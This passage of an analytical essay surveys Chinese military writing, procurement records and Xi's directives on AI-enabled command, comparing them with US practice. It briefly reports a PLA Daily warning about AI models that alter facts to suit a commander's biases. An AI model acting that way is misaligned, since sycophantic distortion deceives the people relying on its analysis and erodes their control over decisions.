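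The PLA writers Iida cites also expected the battlefield to spread into virtual space, including the minds of enemy leaders and commanders. This goes beyond the essay's idea that AI would speed up planning, since misleading an enemy commander may help an army as much as planning faster.

A year later, Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, examined Chinese articles on intelligentized warfare for CNA, a research organisation in the Washington area. They describe the PLA as still working out its concept of a battlefield dominated by AI and autonomy, and they call their study preliminary. Their survey is a better guide to PLA thinking than the single article by Chen that Kania used, because it shows whether an idea recurs. It can't show why an idea recurs, since officers repeat one another and can safely repeat a phrase that Xi has used.

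Chinese experts also watched the United States closely, but they sometimes overestimated what American forces could do. Ryan Fedasiuk of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found this in a 2020 study of their views on AI and future military capabilities. These overestimates help explain the urgency in PLA writing, much of which responded to the Third Offset. American officials advertised ambitious plans, and Chinese officers may have mistaken the plans for existing capabilities. Western analysts could make the same mistake if they read PLA forecasts as descriptions of current Chinese forces.

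In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk and two CSET colleagues searched more than 66,000 Chinese military procurement records from 2020 and identified 343 contracts for AI-related equipment. These records are better evidence than articles because they show what PLA units and defence companies were trying to buy, whereas Kania's essay had mostly shown what officers hoped for. AI contracts made up about half of one per cent of the records, but that share is a poor measure of the PLA's priorities because one contract may be worth as much as a thousand others and the PLA does not publish its secret purchases. A contract also doesn't prove that the equipment arrived or worked.

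Even so, the 343 contracts help test two of the essay's expectations. Autonomous vehicles formed the largest group and command and control one of the smaller ones, which fits poorly with Kania's view that the PLA would concentrate on headquarters. Secrecy may distort this result, since the PLA has more reason to hide its command software than an order for small drones. Many of the suppliers were private technology companies, which supports her expectation about civilian industry much better than the agreements and joint laboratories of 2017 did.

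### The influence of the essay and of the report

Kania was among the first analysts to explain intelligentization in English. In her 2021 article, she refers readers who want early work on the subject to the *China Brief* series that Peter Wood organised.

The traceable influence comes mainly from Kania's longer works. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a research body of the US Air Force, reposted the summary of her *Battlefield Singularity* on its website and directed readers to CNAS for the full report. Later academic writing from Japan and Europe cites that report or the 2021 article. Unlike the essay, the report had a think tank behind it, a preface by the autonomous-weapons specialist Paul Scharre, and enough detail for other researchers to use. Some of these readers encountered the essay's argument indirectly, through passages that Kania reused, but alongside her later doubts.

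The spread of the word "intelligentized" is poor evidence for the influence of either. The Pentagon used it in its 2020 report on China, but by then Xi had used the Chinese term at a Party congress and the Chinese government had put it in a white paper. American officials could have taken the word from those texts, from Kania's testimony or from their own translators. Not everyone adopted her translation. Pollpeter and Kerrigan still preferred "intelligent warfare" in October 2021.

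## What the Chinese military has written and bought since 2022

After Xi Jinping spoke of intelligentization at the October 2022 Party congress, Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, reviewed the roughly 370 articles on military theory that the *PLA Daily* printed in 2023 to learn how the PLA meant to use AI. He found that 132 of them dealt with the subject. Their topics included decision-making (40 articles), unmanned weapons (27), operations against people's minds (14) and battlefield awareness (10).

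By this count, PLA theorists wrote more about command than about drones, as one would expect from Kania's essay. The count is weak evidence of where the PLA puts its effort, because command is a natural subject for military theory and the engineers who build drones publish elsewhere.

### Three phases, and many warnings

Some of these writers expected AI to take over command in three phases. In the first, a commander preparing for battle would ask a language model, trained on accounts of past wars, for similar cases. In the second, the model would turn the commander's guidance into reconnaissance plans, fire plans and eventually a plan for the whole operation. In the third, AI would take part in everything from planning to fighting and would dominate battlefield decisions.

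Their reasons for expecting the third phase are weak. They wrote that AI had outscored more than 90% of candidates in the US bar exam, so it could probably surpass most commanders too. But exam questions have known answers, and nobody is trying to deceive the candidate. They also updated the AlphaGo argument. AlphaGo had learned from human games, but its successor AlphaZero beat it after learning only by playing itself, so they argued that a future AI might foresee wars without studying past ones. This argument has the same flaw as the 2016 version, because a program that plays itself learns only about the simulation it plays in.

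Other writers in the same newspaper that year feared that unmanned weapons might slip out of control or start a war by accident, and that fighting might move too fast for political leaders to contain a crisis. Reconnaissance images and intercepted signals arrive unlabelled and mixed with the enemy's decoys, so they make poor training data. Some wanted a human in the loop on legal and ethical grounds. Takagi concludes that the PLA knows these problems about as well as American writers do and is betting on AI anyway, because it expects new forms of war to make many of them irrelevant. PLA writers compared them to the horse manure that once covered London's streets, which stopped being a problem when cars replaced horses.

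Chinese specialists had similar doubts before ChatGPT appeared. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a June 2024 CSET report, Sam Bresnick reviewed 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022. Some of the experts questioned whether China had the technology for intelligentized warfare and whether AI was trustworthy enough for it. Bresnick also noted that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for such a war.

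In the largest survey, *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) ran keyword searches on more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026. In 2018, 45 articles stated that a human commander has the last word when forces use AI in operations, and by 2025 the yearly count had reached 153.

Most of that increase comes from overall growth in articles about AI, from 967 to 2,513 a year. The share giving the assurance rose only from about 5% to 6%. The assurance is also weaker than it sounds. Lim writes that *PLA Daily* authors let commanders delegate limited autonomy to machines as long as the commanders can intervene, which is compatible with a human on the loop.

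The survey weakens one of the essay's arguments. Kania suggested that worries about human control might not constrain the PLA, partly because its writers had said so little about them. PLA writers now discuss the issue regularly in the CMC's own newspaper, and they favour keeping the commander in control. Lim treats this as evidence of the institution's authorised position and does not claim to know what officers privately believe.

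A commander can also approve every plan and still have little control over decisions if an AI model shows him only analysis that agrees with him. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the *PLA Daily* called for action against the "severe threat" of AI models that alter facts to suit a user's biases.

### What the PLA has asked for

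CSET used the PLA's purchasing records for *Harnessed Lightning* and has since returned to them. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals (invitations for companies to bid) that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They defined "AI-related" broadly, to include virtual reality and data storage, and looked closely at requests concerning command, intelligence and targeting.

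Several PLA units wanted help with decisions. One asked for software to sort reports of certain events by time and place and predict "the future direction of such events". Another made the request closest to the essay's subject, for an aid to help operational-level commanders plan their responses to "major international and domestic events". A third wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

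The PLA's targeting requests give a hint about human control. American doctrine divides targeting into six steps: find a target, fix its location and identity, track it, choose the weapon and timing, strike, and assess the damage. Most of the requests concerned the first three steps, and a few concerned the last. The decision to attack comes in between, and Probasco and colleagues describe no request for a machine to make it alone. That is only weakly reassuring, because the PLA is unlikely to advertise such a system to commercial bidders.

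The requests describe people as commanders whom the software assists or operators who read its displays. None of the quoted requests contains a rule about who must approve an attack. The study's statement that the PLA wants decision aids partly to make up for weak officers remains an inference Kania made in 2017, and none of these requests supports it.

The study also does not count requests by task, because many were too vague to sort, so it cannot show whether the PLA puts more effort into headquarters or into drones. The requests have since disappeared from the internet, and the study omits its citations to them because the documents are sensitive, so the findings are hard for anyone else to check.

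Most of the budgets were small, and many units wanted the finished product within three to six months. Probasco and colleagues interpret this as prototyping, with the PLA trying many cheap projects and expecting some to fail. They found no requests for major weapons systems. They could not tell from the documents whether any proposal led to a working system that the PLA adopted.

Some units wanted commercial language models. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026) describes an August 2025 request for a system built on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The system was to do office work such as translating, answering questions and drafting documents, and also to analyse flight paths. Another unit wanted DeepSeek for a task much closer to combat, helping to command a group of unmanned vehicles.

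In May 2025 a PLA laboratory also requested sixteen Nvidia H100s, American chips that the United States restricts for export to China. McFaul and Bresnick count hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026, although many other documents require domestic technology. They cannot tell how many American chips the PLA uses.

### What it has bought, and from whom

A contract award goes a step beyond a request because the PLA has chosen a supplier and usually agreed on a price. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024, with 1,560 different winners. The 2,090 notices that gave a price add up to $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. The total is tiny compared with a military budget of several hundred billion dollars, but the researchers had no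 access to classified contracts.

They then studied the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. Of these, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned firms or the research institutions. The state-owned firms won larger contracts, worth $242.9 million in total, compared with $100.8 million for the companies that reported no state ownership. Some of those companies probably have ties to the state that they do not advertise.

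The most successful of these companies was iFlytek Digital, which has close links to the speech-recognition firm iFlytek and won 20 contracts. One was for an 辅助决策系统 (a system for assisting decisions), the same cautious phrase the Joint Staff Department had used in 2016. With this contract, a civilian company is selling the PLA the kind of product Kania's essay was about, though the award doesn't show that any headquarters uses it.

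### Xi's orders and the military journals

On 30 July 2026 Xi led a Politburo study session on military modernisation. According to Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026), he called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and for work on the military's information network "to gradually establish an intelligent military system". He also demanded rigorous testing under combat conditions, better supervision of major projects and a continued fight against corruption.

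An instruction from Xi is the best available evidence of what the PLA prioritizes, since every general and procurement office has to respond to it, but it is poor evidence of what the PLA has achieved. Nearly nine years after he first told the PLA to speed up intelligentization, he was asking it to build the system "gradually". In Xinhua's account, he mentioned unmanned technology and networks but not command decisions, and he set no rule on human control.

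A month later, two articles in *China Military Science* discussed command. Internetua, a Ukrainian technology site, described them on 26 August in what appears to be a translation of a Bloomberg report. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote that algorithms should produce the best plans and that AI should automate decision-making in real time. In the second article, scholars from Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology proposed that humans and machines make decisions together, with algorithms helping commanders process information and develop plans.

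Zhu's proposal is closer to the essay's prediction than almost anything Kania could cite in 2017, and Zhu, as a general in charge of a military university, carries more weight than a contributor to a news site. But the proposal's significance depends largely on which decisions Zhu would automate. Shooting down an incoming missile and committing a brigade are both real-time decisions, and militaries already automate the first. Under Mattis's rules for reading such sources, a signed journal article is an opinion until a senior body adopts it. The other article in the same issue also kept the commander in charge.

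The *PLA Daily* continued the theme on 24 October with an essay on the trend of military intelligentization. It opened with Friedrich Engels's remark that new technology forces changes in ways of fighting, often against the commander's will. The remark is close to the PLA maxim that technology determines tactics. Ten days later, the newspaper's *浅析AI赋能机理* (2026), an analysis of how AI adds to combat power, described AI as entering every step of operations.

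### What is known to be in use

Evidence of AI command systems in service is scarce. Defense One (2025) named two Chinese systems. "War Skull" is a war-gaming program whose second version came out in 2020. Its value in real combat is uncertain. "Aiwu LLM+", from a laboratory at the university of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, combines a language model with a virtual assistant to help plan tasks. Both systems have been developed, but there is no public record of a combat headquarters using either.

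The most extreme Chinese project is an AI that plays the top commander. CASAWI's *World's First AI Military Commander Developed and Confined in a Chinese Lab* reports that a research team gave the program full authority in large virtual exercises, where it stands in for human commanders who cannot attend. The team contrasted it with the US Army's AI, which acts only as a commander's "virtual staff". This is the clearest Chinese departure from the American model, but the program gives orders only to simulated forces. The team may have built it because generals are busy and simulations need to run many times.

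Press reports can blur this distinction. CW Pakistan, a technology magazine, called China's deployment of a system for commanding battalions "tangible and documented", but the system's reported results came from a simulation.

Weapons are easier to see, and at a parade in Beijing in September 2025 the PLA showed ground robots, underwater and aerial drones, and unmanned jets meant to fly alongside piloted ones. The parade did not show how much these vehicles can do without an operator. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, a chapter from the American research institute NBR, says that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far AI has spread through the PLA's forces. It also says that the PLA's own researchers consider AI-enabled command a distant prospect.

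### Is the effort working?

In *China's AI Arsenal* (*Foreign Affairs*, March 2026), the CSET researchers Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul make the best-documented case that the PLA is advancing. They argue that it "is delivering" and that many cheap experiments will add up to progress, because users learn something even from a failed prototype. The contract awards give this some support. The PLA published 1,039 AI-related awards from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of about a fifth. Units can also use commercial models such as DeepSeek's instead of waiting for the slow state-owned arms industry to build its own.

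The three authors concede that the PLA has little combat experience and lacks much of the data it needs, such as the electronic signatures of enemy radars. They also point to Ukraine, where armies found that owning drones was much easier than training crews, planning attacks and avoiding their own side's aircraft.

Bresnick had earlier stressed the obstacles in a December 2024 *Foreign Affairs* article, which CSET's *The Obstacles to China's AI Power* (2024) summarises. Bresnick's *China Bets Big on Military AI* lists three of them: China depended on foreign chips, it was unclear whether the PLA had enough skilled people, and centralised decision-making might keep the PLA from using decision aids well. The last point recalls Kania's second thoughts about centralised command.

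The chip shortage seems the weakest of these objections where command is concerned. John Costello of WireScreen, a commercial data firm, found that American export controls caused shortages but did not stop the PLA from getting Nvidia hardware, often through middlemen or inside servers labelled as domestic. The laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s planned to run existing DeepSeek and Alibaba models small enough to run on a handful of those chips. A shortage hinders training new models more than it hinders using existing ones in a headquarters.

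Lim's objection about data is stronger. A program that recognises ships is trained on images, but one that plans a campaign needs figures from officers on how many launchers work and how well the crews shoot. Suppose a brigade has 60 working launchers, but its commander reports 90 because he has seen his superiors purged. The software will plan for 90, and a third of the planned salvo will not be fired.

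The CMC evidently knows about false reporting, since new disciplinary rules at the end of 2025 warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". Yet Lim found no *PLA Daily* article that connects pressure to misreport with the quality of the data that military AI would use. Lim acknowledges that the newspaper's writers may see the connection but be unable to publish it, because that would mean blaming Xi's own campaign. Nobody outside the PLA has measured how bad the reporting is, so the size of the effect is unknown. But false reporting should harm planning software much more than sensors or target recognition. That would make AI for headquarters, the essay's main subject, the harder half of the PLA's programme.

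CSET and the sceptics disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. CSET's evidence is mostly about how many things the PLA is trying, while the sceptics ask whether a large, frightened organisation can combine the results. Both accounts would fit a PLA that has hundreds of prototypes but no dependable AI-enabled joint command.

### The American comparison

Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul found that many Chinese projects resemble American ones. The PLA wants large numbers of cheap drones, as the Pentagon did in its Replicator programme, and a network linking the sensors and weapons of every service, which the Pentagon is also building. The three researchers think the PLA differs in its interest in software that follows foreign news, predicts unrest and manipulates opinion. Predicting unrest has an American precedent, since DARPA began funding a system in 2007 to forecast political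 crises.

They also contrast the two sides on human control, writing that the United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" while the PLA may be tempted to use AI as an alternative to its inexperienced officers. Kania drew much the same contrast in her 2017 essay. The American standard is looser than this contrast implies, because "appropriate" does not specify whether a person must approve each strike.

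In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, the AI-enabled Maven targeting system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to *Newsweek*'s *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). That is an average of one target every 86 seconds or less. Many officers can review targets at once, and they may have approved some long before the strikes, so the rate alone doesn't prove that review was careless. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

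Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026) reports that PLA authors wrote more about American wartime AI that spring. In *China's military mouthpiece said AI-driven warfare was at a "turning point"*, Loosley (2026) cites a *South China Morning Post* report on a PLA commentary that called it inevitable and necessary for the Chinese military to embrace AI. The same post lists another headline from that newspaper about China warning the United States against letting AI "determine life and death" in battle.

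Chinese officials have publicly supported human control, at least when they address Americans. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed, according to the White House, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. CNA's *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow* (2026) reports that the defence minister, Dong Jun, called for more dialogue on AI at a forum in Beijing in September 2026. Such statements are easy to make, and the nuclear one doesn't cover conventional weapons.

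The AI company Anthropic asked for assurances that the US military would not use its model for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The US government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).
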